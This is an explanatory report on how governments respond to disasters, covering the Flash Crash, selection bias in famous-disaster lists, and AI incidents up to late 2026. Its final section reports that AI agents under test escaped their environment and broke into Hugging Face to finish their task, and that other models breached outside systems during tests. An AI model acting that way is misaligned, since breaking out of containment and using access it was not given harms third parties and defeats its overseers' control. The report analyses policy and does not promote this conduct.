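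The market-wide trading halts were not triggered on May 6, 2010, because the Dow fell by about 9 percent and the first threshold was 10 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. The rules were better suited to a crash that lasted all day than to one that lasted minutes.

On June 10, 35 days after the Flash Crash, the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. It expected the exchanges to start using the pauses as early as the next day. The exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), had proposed the rule, which began as a six-month trial. In September the SEC (2010) extended it to about 1,000 large companies and some exchange-traded funds, which investors can trade like shares. It also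 clarified when exchanges could cancel mistaken trades.

The pauses stopped trading in a share only after it had traded at a bad price. The limit up-limit down system blocks such trades. According to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*, it allows trades only within 5 percent of the average price over the previous five minutes for the most heavily traded shares, and within 10 percent for others. The SEC approved it in 2012, along with a lower threshold for market-wide halts, and both took effect in April 2013.

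The first hard test of these rules came on August 24, 2015, when American shares dropped sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 percent, short of the new 7 percent threshold for a market-wide halt, but the price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Unlike in the 2010 flash crash, no large companies traded at a cent.

The pauses created a different problem for exchange-traded funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund and sell the shares when the fund is cheaper. When many of those shares had stopped trading or had not yet opened, traders could not be sure what a fund was worth. The price of one fund that held every company in the S&P 500 briefly fell more than 40 percent, though the index had fallen far less. The exchanges spent the next two years changing how shares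 and funds reopen after a pause.

The halts therefore prevented the most absurd prices but did not keep the market orderly. Halts worked better in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when market-wide halts stopped trading on four days and it restarted smoothly each time. We can't tell whether prices would have fallen further without them.

### Knight Capital and the systems rule

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was using new software that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. An old program on that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

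The market access rule had been in force for more than a year and was supposed to prevent this kind of failure. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the rule. The single-stock pauses were not much help, because most of the 154 stocks involved did not move 10 percent within five minutes. A safeguard that monitors prices can miss a program that is losing money fast if no single price moves enough to trigger it.

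In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures. Failures at exchanges also prompted the rule, including Nasdaq's mishandling of Facebook's first day of trading in 2012 and a three-hour shutdown in 2013. It did not cover brokers' own trading systems, such as the one that had failed at Knight. The SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

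### The consolidated audit trail

The Flash Crash showed that the CFTC had more complete trading records than the SEC. E-mini contracts traded on a single exchange, which gave the CFTC a record of every trade and the account behind it. Share trading was spread over many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these records as slow, complex and prone to error.

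The SEC proposed a single record of all orders and trades on May 26, 2010, 20 days after the crash. It adopted the rule in July 2012 and told the exchanges and FINRA to design and run the system jointly. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The exchanges and FINRA missed the first deadline in 2017 and replaced the company building the system in 2019. In July 2024, fourteen years and two months after the crash, they told the SEC that the system was complete.

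The SEC estimated in 2016 that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $56 million a year to run, but its budget for 2025 was $248 million. One reason is that the system took in 154 trillion records in 2024, while its designers had expected about 15 trillion a year. The exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities won a lawsuit over the funding in 2025.

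Privacy was the other main objection, since the original plan would have gathered personal details about millions of investors in one database. The SEC dropped social security numbers in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of Americans in 2025. In January 2026 it let the operators delete the details they had already collected. Investigators can still follow an order from one exchange to another, but they depend on a system from the 1980s to identify some of the traders. These changes reduce both what the regulator can see and what a hacker could steal.

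On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Companies would keep reporting substantially the same information, but to the SEC or a contractor it chose. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register (SEC, 2026). National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that brokers and their customers will probably still bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges. Accounting Today had reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

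The SEC's proposal to take control of the audit trail makes it less likely that the government will abolish the system. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, called for abolishing it, and that the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, contributed to that plan. Atkins now wants to keep the audit trail but lower its cost, which had already fallen to about $156 million in the 2026 budget.

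Even when complete, the audit trail covers shares and options but not futures. According to the official account, the Flash Crash began in futures, so the SEC would still have to combine the audit trail with the futures exchange's records to reconstruct a similar crash.

### Rules for the algorithms themselves

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed rules for automated trading programs. Firms that sent automated orders directly to futures exchanges would have had to register, test their programs, set limits on orders and keep their source code available to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena.

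Trading firms objected most strongly to the proposal's source code provision. Source code is often their most valuable secret, and they doubted the government could keep it safe. A revised version in 2016 would have required a vote of the commissioners before staff could demand code, but this did not satisfy the critics. One of them, Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, became chairman after the 2016 election. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. Six months later it adopted principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading but let them choose how.

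Congress ordered a report on the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading but did not fill the gap in the rules. The order was part of the 2018 law that raised the threshold for strict bank regulation, and SEC staff delivered the report two years later (SEC 2020). Since 2017, an American rule has required employees of FINRA's member firms who are mainly responsible for designing share-trading algorithms to pass an exam and register.

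Europe went further. Germany passed a law in 2013 that made high-frequency traders get a licence, required controls on their systems and made firms label every order that came from an algorithm. The European Union adopted a similar but broader directive in 2014. It requires firms to test their algorithms, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and tell regulators that they use algorithmic trading. Regulators can also demand details of a firm's strategies. The EU rules took effect in January 2018, nearly eight years after the crash.

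The Flash Crash only partly explains the European rules. The EU was already due to revise its main law on financial markets, and the financial crisis had made governments more willing to regulate. Legislators could add rules on algorithms to a law they were going to pass anyway, much as the US Congress attached aviation and nuclear laws to budget bills.

The European approach has not prevented every failure, including in Britain, which kept the EU's rules on algorithms after leaving. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion, more than three thousand times the intended sale, went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell briefly across Europe, and British regulators fined the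 bank £61.6 million.

### Why the trading halts came first

The quickest measures were cheap and had the industry's support. Exchanges proposed the pauses in trading of single stocks, and most traders benefit when prices are sensible. A pause also stops all traders at the same time, so it puts no firm at a disadvantage to its competitors. It works because it applies to private trading venues as well as exchanges, so traders can't avoid it by sending their orders elsewhere in the American market.

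Rival exchanges had to build and pay for an audit trail that mainly helped their regulator. The CFTC's proposal threatened trade secrets and was still unfinished when the agency's leadership changed. Both measures faced years of argument while the public was losing interest in a crash that had reversed within the hour. This is close to what Coffee's theory predicts.

The CFTC may also have been right to drop its proposal. Reading one firm's code would not reveal how it would interact with thousands of other programs, and research on the Flash Crash suggests that a crash can happen while the fastest programs behave normally. But this argument applies mainly to source code, and is a much weaker reason to reject testing and limits on orders, which might have caught Knight's mistake.

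Trading halts also do not cover every market. On October 15, 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within about twelve minutes, with no clear cause. The SEC's new price bands did not cover government bonds, and the audit trail does not include them.

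## Why lists of famous disasters overstate the response rate

*Exxon Valdez*, Enron and the Flash Crash are well known partly because new rules followed them. People predicting how governments will respond to AI harm often start from disasters like these, which makes governments look more responsive than they are.

### How the bias gets in

The simplest mistake is to estimate how often laws follow disasters using cases chosen because a law followed. Such cases are reasonable for measuring how long laws take.

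Listing disasters from memory instead creates a similar problem, because a law helps people remember the disaster behind it. Lawyers, regulators and historians retell the story whenever they explain where the law came from. *Exxon Valdez* is a standard example of a disaster that changed the law, but few people now remember the *Argo Merchant* spill of 1976. Congress passed the Port and Tanker Safety Act two years after that spill but failed to agree on a liability and compensation bill. The *Exxon Valdez* spill is also better known because its oil fouled the Alaskan coast, while the wind carried most of the *Argo Merchant*'s oil out to sea.

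A researcher can also overstate the response rate by defining a focusing event as one that changed the political agenda. Birkland's term "potential focusing event" avoids this, but the problem can return when a researcher chooses which events to compare. DeLeo and colleagues modelled COVID-19 as one of several outbreaks, including SARS, swine flu and Ebola, so that one pandemic's peculiarities would not dominate their results. However, they chose prominent outbreaks, and an outbreak becomes prominent partly through the attention they wanted to measure.

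Sometimes a disaster gets credit for a rule that was already being developed. In June 2024 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) required railroads to keep electronic records of the hazardous materials on each train, so that emergency crews would know what was on board. Congress had ordered the rule in 2015, and the docket number on the final rule, PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2024), dates from 2016. Yet the trade magazine Progressive Railroading reported that the agency had drafted the rule in response to a February 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. The U.S. Department of Transportation encouraged this impression by quoting an official on what firefighters there had told the agency. In its proposal, *Hazardous Materials* (2023), PHMSA conceded that electronic records might not have changed the outcome in East Palestine.

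The derailment may still have sped up the rule, since the agency published its proposal less than five months after the derailment and more than seven years after Congress's order. But a careful researcher could not credit the derailment with causing the rule.

Finally, governments look more responsive if every new law counts equally. The 1980 law that raised fines for nuclear safety violations and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would each count as one response, although the Oil Pollution Act changed its industry far more. A law that only paid for disaster relief would also count, unless the researcher had excluded such laws beforehand.

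### How 10 percent can look like 72 percent

Suppose there have been 200 comparable accidents and 20 of them led to a law, so the true response rate is 10 percent. A writer then lists the 25 most famous accidents, 18 of which led to a law. The response rate calculated from this list is 72 percent, even if every entry is accurate.

The error arises because 90 percent of the accidents with a law became famous (18 of 20), but only about 4 percent of those without one did (7 of 180). A law therefore made an accident about 23 times as likely to be on the list. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of accidents with a law divided by the number without:

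*odds on the list = true odds × (chance of fame with a law ÷ chance of fame without one)*

*18/7 ≈ 20/180 × 23*

Suppose a list has a response rate of 72 percent. By the same formula, the true rate is 56 percent if a law made an accident twice as likely to become famous, and 34 percent if a law made it five times as likely. Nobody has measured this ratio for disasters in general, so a list of famous ones isn't enough to calculate the true rate.

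### Why six cases are not enough

Many arguments about disasters and regulation rest on a handful of examples. Suppose a forecaster has six cases, and governments responded in five. A common way to estimate the underlying rate is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and then update it on the cases:

*average estimate = (5 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 75%*

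The 95 percent interval runs from about 42 to 96 percent, so the six cases are compatible with governments responding less than half the time or almost always.

Even this wide interval is too narrow if the forecaster chose famous cases, because the calculation assumes a random sample. A forecaster could easily draw five responses in six from the invented list of 25 accidents, but the calculation would then give less than one chance in 100,000 that the true rate was 10 percent or lower. With 60 famous cases and 50 responses, the interval would shrink to about 72 to 91 percent, making the forecaster more confident in an estimate that is still too high.

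If the forecaster also remembers three cases in which the government did not respond, the average estimate falls from 75 to 55 percent, with an interval of about 26 to 81 percent. There are at least three good candidates for such cases.

### Equifax, Sandy Hook and East Palestine

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken personal data, including Social Security numbers. The breach affected about 147 million people. Congress held hearings. In October the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a rule that would have stopped many financial companies from using contract terms to block class-action lawsuits. Over the next seven years Congress passed no general law on how companies must protect personal data.

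Congress did make credit freezes free in May 2018, in a law that also loosened the rules for mid-sized banks. A freeze makes it harder for a thief to open an account in someone else's name, but it doesn't prevent the data from being stolen. New York went further that year by applying its cybersecurity regulation to credit bureaus. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and improve its security in a settlement with federal agencies and states.

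After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, President Obama announced 23 executive actions, but the larger changes he wanted required Congress to act. In April 2013, a proposal to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online won 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. A ban on assault weapons won 40 votes. New York had tightened its own gun law a month after the shooting, and Connecticut did so in April.

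In June 2022, a month after an attacker killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first major gun-control law since Sandy Hook. Among other things, the law tightened background checks on buyers under 21. Sandy Hook therefore counts as having led to a federal response if the time limit is ten years but not if it is two, although Uvalde better explains the law's timing.

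In the most recent of the three cases, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio, on February 3, 2023. Nobody died, but many residents had to leave their homes. Ohio's senators at the time, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, soon introduced a Railway Safety Act, and a Senate committee approved it. According to News 5 Cleveland's *3 years after East Palestine Congress looks to take another shot* (2026), the full Senate never voted on it because the majority leader did not think enough Republicans would support it.

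In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add similar rail safety measures to a $580 billion transport bill, with President Trump's support and over its own chairman's objections, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*. The bill then stalled. In July, Ogozalek and Marquette's *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (2026) reported that the chair of the relevant Senate committee was leaning against adding rail safety to a short-term extension of the existing transport law. In early December, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* reported that the full House had never voted on the bill and that lawmakers would probably leave it to the next Congress, which might start over. By then, 46 months after the derailment, Congress had still not passed a law in response.

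Eight weeks after the East Palestine derailment, Ohio enacted a law requiring two-person crews on freight trains and detectors every 10 to 15 miles along the track (Trains, *Ohio governor signs bill with rail safety rules, Cincinnati Southern provision*, 2023). The federal railroad regulator also adopted a rule on two-person crews in April 2024, but it had proposed the rule six months before the derailment, and the train that derailed had a crew of three.

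The federal Department of Transportation also disbanded its rail safety advisory committee in August 2025, according to WVXU's *Rep. Emilia Sykes introduces new railway safety bill* (2026). The department's rail agency announced in January 2026 that it would bring the committee back, but with only half as many members.

The response rate for these three events is zero if we count only federal statutes that target the underlying risk and were enacted within two years, but 100 percent if a binding state rule is enough. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any response rate whose author doesn't explain what counts as a response.

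These three events are also famous, so adding them to a list of successes does not make the list representative. Few people could name one of the rail accidents that the NTSB has investigated since the East Palestine derailment. *Three years after Norfolk Southern train disaster, finish job on rail safety*, by a resident of the town who campaigns for the rail bill, puts the number at more than 50 (Allison, 2026).

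### How to build a fairer estimate

A researcher should start with a register that someone compiled for another purpose, such as accident investigators' files, and include every event above a set level of severity. The threshold could be five deaths or a million gallons of oil spilled, but not the amount of news coverage, because laws and lawmakers affect how much attention an event gets. The large studies of natural disasters and mass shootings selected events roughly this way. Registers work better for plane crashes than for stolen data, because a company may never discover or report a theft.

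The researcher should also choose the time limit for a response before looking at what happened, because choosing it afterwards makes it too easy to extend the limit until a favourite case counts. Using both two and five years would distinguish quick responses from slow ones.

Whoever classifies the laws should not know which accident each law supposedly followed. They could read every new law and rule in a field and mark each as tightening control, loosening it or neither. A second person should repeat the work to show how often reasonable people disagree. Someone else can then match the laws with the accidents by date.

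Recent events need separate treatment because governments may still respond to them. In November 2026, CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* quoted Senator Ted Cruz as saying he wanted to pass the aviation bill that resulted from the January 2025 Washington midair collision before the new year. A researcher who recorded a failure to respond in November might have had to correct it in January.

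Some recent accidents have not led to a law but still could. Counting them as failures makes the response rate too low, while leaving them out makes it too high, because the only recent accidents that remain are those with unusually fast responses. Suppose 60 accidents happened at least five years ago and 40 happened exactly two years ago. Of the older 60, six led to a law within two years and another six did so in the next three. Of the recent 40, four have led to a law so far.

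| Treatment of the 36 unfinished cases | Calculation | Five-year response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 16 ÷ 100 | 16% |
| Leave them out | 16 ÷ 64 | 25% |
| Count them only for the two years observed | 1 − (90/100 × 48/54) | 20% |

The last calculation is a simple form of survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Ninety of the 100 accidents had no law after two years. Of those 90, 54 were older accidents, and 48 of these still had no law after five years. Multiplying the two shares gives an 80 percent chance of no law within five years, or a 20 percent response rate.

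The researcher should then compare this rate with the rate in similar periods without an accident. Gun laws show why. If every American state had passed laws tightening gun control at random, at the average rate of 0.7 a year, each would have had a 75 percent chance of passing at least one in any two years, with or without a shooting:

*chance of at least one law in two years = 1 − e^(−0.7 × 2) ≈ 75%*

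The real chance was probably lower, because some states pass many more gun laws than others.

### A list of warning signs for AI

*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes 12 events in the history of other technologies. They include nuclear accidents, the discovery of the ozone hole, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and unethical medical experiments. Ten of the 12 entries record some effect on policy.

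AI Impacts presented these events as examples, not as a response rate, and warned that it had researched some more thoroughly than others. The list would be a poor source for such a rate, partly because AI Impacts describes warning signs as events whose resulting policies shape an industry for decades, so events without such lasting effects don't fit the description. The list includes Three Mile Island but not the similar incident at Davis-Besse.

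The list also counts some policies twice. It attributes European restrictions on genetically modified organisms to both the cloning of Dolly the sheep and mad cow disease. It also attributes the National Research Act of 1974 to both the Tuskegee syphilis study and the Willowbrook hepatitis study. The ten successes are therefore only eight separate results.

It is also doubtful that some of the listed events caused the regulation credited to them. AI Impacts itself notes that American nuclear regulation was already getting stricter before Three Mile Island. AI Impacts also credits the ozone hole with both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, but governments signed the convention two months before scientists published the discovery.

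A stricter count would include only events that led to a binding rule on the risk they revealed. Dolly and mad cow disease would not count, because neither involved the crops that Europe restricted. A 1960s experiment in which doctors injected elderly patients with cancer cells would not count either, because the result AI Impacts records is that more hospitals set up review committees, not a binding rule. Seven of the 12 events, or 58 percent, would still count.

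One of the failures, the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, also needs updating. AI Impacts found that it had led to no significant policy change by 2023, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for some dangerous research on viruses. These corrections change how many events count as successes, but they don't add the events missing from the list, so it still can't be used to estimate a response rate.

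The newsletter The Option Space used a better method to study when warning shots lead to international agreements, deliberately choosing cases with different outcomes. But it also chose cases that people often cite in discussions of AI governance, so forgotten accidents had little chance of being included.

### Whether very large disasters are the right comparison

People who expect an AI disaster to bring regulation may be thinking of something like Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident that spread radioactive material across Europe. If so, the average response to hundreds of derailments and oil spills would understate the chance of regulation. DeLeo and colleagues note that severe or widespread events can be more influential, and the gun study found that more laws tightening gun rules followed shootings that killed at least ten people, though this finding rests on only 11 cases.

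People would remember a disaster as large as Chernobyl whether or not a law followed, so a list of disasters that large gives a nearly unbiased estimate of how often laws follow. This works only if the list includes every disaster of that size.

Only two nuclear accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have received the highest rating on the international scale, so we can list every case. The newsletter The Option Space notes that Chernobyl led to two binding treaties within five months, while Fukushima led only to a non-binding international plan. It attributes the speed after Chernobyl partly to the damage in other countries and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had the staff and standing to draft a treaty.

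National governments did respond strongly to Fukushima. Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and Germany decided to close its own. If national responses count, both accidents produced one. But two responses in two cases give an average estimate of 75 percent for the response rate, with an interval from 29 to 99 percent. Even a complete list of very large disasters has too few cases for a precise estimate.

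A large death toll doesn't guarantee a protective law either. COVID-19 killed far more people than any nuclear accident, but the laws Congress passed in the pandemic's first months did not aim to prevent another one.

Very large disasters are much better evidence of how governments would respond to an AI catastrophe than of whether a smaller accident would bring regulation in time to prevent one. People readily forget smaller accidents that change nothing, so lists of famous disasters overstate the response rate most for accidents of that size.

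Famous cases can still help with other questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and finds that researchers use it to describe strategic problems, to learn from approaches that failed and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires a representative sample. For example, researchers can study how governments agreed on two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, even though one case can't establish how likely they are to do so again.

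## What governments have done after AI incidents so far

Governments have responded to several kinds of AI incident. Binding action took days or weeks when an official could suspend a company's permission to operate, and seven to 20 months when a legislature had to pass a law. After one company's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, members of Congress introduced bills within a week, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December.

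All the incidents in the table are well known, so they can't show how often governments respond. The table gives the first binding act by the government named in each row.

| Incident | Government | First proposal | First binding act | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, March 2018 | Arizona | None needed | Governor suspends Uber's tests, March 2018 | 8 days |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | California | None needed | Regulator suspends Cruise's permits, October 2023 | 22 days |
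| Fake nude images of schoolgirls, October 2023 | US Congress | Take It Down bill, June 2024 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months |
| Sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, around New Year 2026 | European Union | Amendments to a pending bill, early 2026 | Ban enters into force in July 2026 and applies from December 2 | 7 months (11 until it applies) |
| Suicide of a 14-year-old chatbot user, February 2024 | California | State bill, January 2025 | Companion chatbot law, October 2025 | 20 months |
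| AI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | US federal government | Senate bill, July 2026 | None by early December 2026 | Nearly 5 months so far |

### Cars, deepfakes and chatbots

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona's governor, who had welcomed Uber's tests, suspended them eight days later. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

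Both suspensions applied to a single company. A general federal rule came only in June 2021, 39 months after Herzberg's death, when the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, so the Uber crash was at most one of its causes. The agency relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025.

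Congress passed no law on self-driving cars after the Uber crash, but the crash may have helped stop a bill that would have loosened regulation. The House had passed a bill in 2017 that would have let companies put many more driverless cars on the road, and a similar bill stalled in the Senate in 2018. A count of new safety laws would not include any such effect.

Congress did legislate on sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual acts, by passing the Take It Down Act. In October 2023, girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas learned that classmates had used AI to make such images of them. Some of the girls and their parents campaigned for a law. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the person shown. It also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid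 request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Platforms had until May 2026, 31 months after the school incidents, to set up a removal process.

The European ban followed a scandal around New Year 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks. EU legislators took longer, but they already had a suitable bill, a set of changes to the EU's AI rules that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. They added a ban on AI systems that make such images. The law's main purpose was still to simplify the rules and postpone the requirements for high-risk uses of AI.

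Lawsuits led to the chatbot laws. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Few people knew about the case until his mother sued the company that October. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law 20 months after Setzer's death and 12 months after the lawsuit. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

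New York had already required a similar procedure for responding to suicidal users, in a budget law passed in May 2025. In 2026, the governors of Oregon and Idaho signed chatbot bills within a week of each other (LexBlog, 2026). Congress moved more slowly than the states. A House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children in December 2025, some of which covered chatbots, but Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the parties disagreed on broader measures, including whether federal law should override state law.

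The deepfake and chatbot laws protect children and victims of sexual abuse, whom few politicians want to be seen opposing. The laws also restrict particular uses of AI and leave developers free to build more capable models. They are therefore better evidence of how governments will respond when AI harms an identifiable young person than of how they will respond when a developer loses control of its own system.

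### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. DW reported that the agents did this to complete their assigned task.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a framework for testing the most advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

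Two more bills followed on July 23. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require outside reviews and incident reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

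Three bills followed within a week of the disclosure, but supporters had at least two of them ready beforehand. The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Lieu and Moran then cited the break-in when they announced the bill. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on June 4, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI admitted its role, so he can hardly have written it in response to that admission.

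Kingdon's theory predicts this, so the time to the first bill is a poor measure of how fast Congress reacts to an AI incident. The Stop Rogue AI Act is a better candidate for a new response. Two House members from opposite parties announced it on September 9, 55 days after the disclosure, and cited the Hugging Face incident. The bill would ask a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), but guidelines alone would not bind anyone.

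By then the Hugging Face case was no longer the only one, because Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts showed the need for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

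The politics were much less favourable to regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The next day President Trump rejected AI industry leaders' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The House had only that week left before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections.

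### Laws and controls that came before the break-in

Three states had already passed laws on the most advanced AI models before the Hugging Face break-in. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, Illinois legislators passed a stricter bill that also requires independent audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Counting these laws as responses to the break-in would repeat the mistake people made with the railroad rule after East Palestine.

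The Illinois law may nevertheless have changed what Congress was willing to consider. When the Illinois House passed its bill in May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that safety advocates would no longer accept weak federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan still included a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models, but by December none of the leading federal proposals would override stronger state laws. The break-in and the elections may have contributed to this change, but the argument for it was already being made in May.

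The Trump administration had also begun to control who could use new models, although its exact current requirements are unclear. In June the president signed an order creating a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

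In practice, the government's control went further. On June 12 the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted them on June 30 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public access, and it calls the result de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress.

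CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 17, 2026) described officials deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases.

The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October it was still secret, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before models are released would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

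Developers therefore seem to need the government's agreement before releasing their most powerful models, but no published rule requires it. The strongest known federal action, the export controls, came a month before the break-in, in reaction to what new models could do. The first White House reaction to the break-in itself was much milder. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reproduced on its page *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

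### The White House accord

On September 29, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promise to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, and bring in outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it is not a protective response. Trump called the approach "self-policing". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

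The break-in was one of several possible causes of the accord. In the weeks before the accord, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. But the accord includes controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which is close to what went wrong in July. As with the American drug law of 1938, the incident may explain a particular provision better than it explains why there was an agreement at all.

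On December 3 officials met the companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have outside auditors less than six months after the break-in, whereas Illinois does not require audits until 2028.

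A voluntary agreement has the advantage of speed, but the accord could also make a statute less urgent, as Britain's voluntary committee on drug safety did after thalidomide. Companies can choose lenient auditors and leave the accord if a competitor gains by ignoring it.

### Congress after the midterm elections

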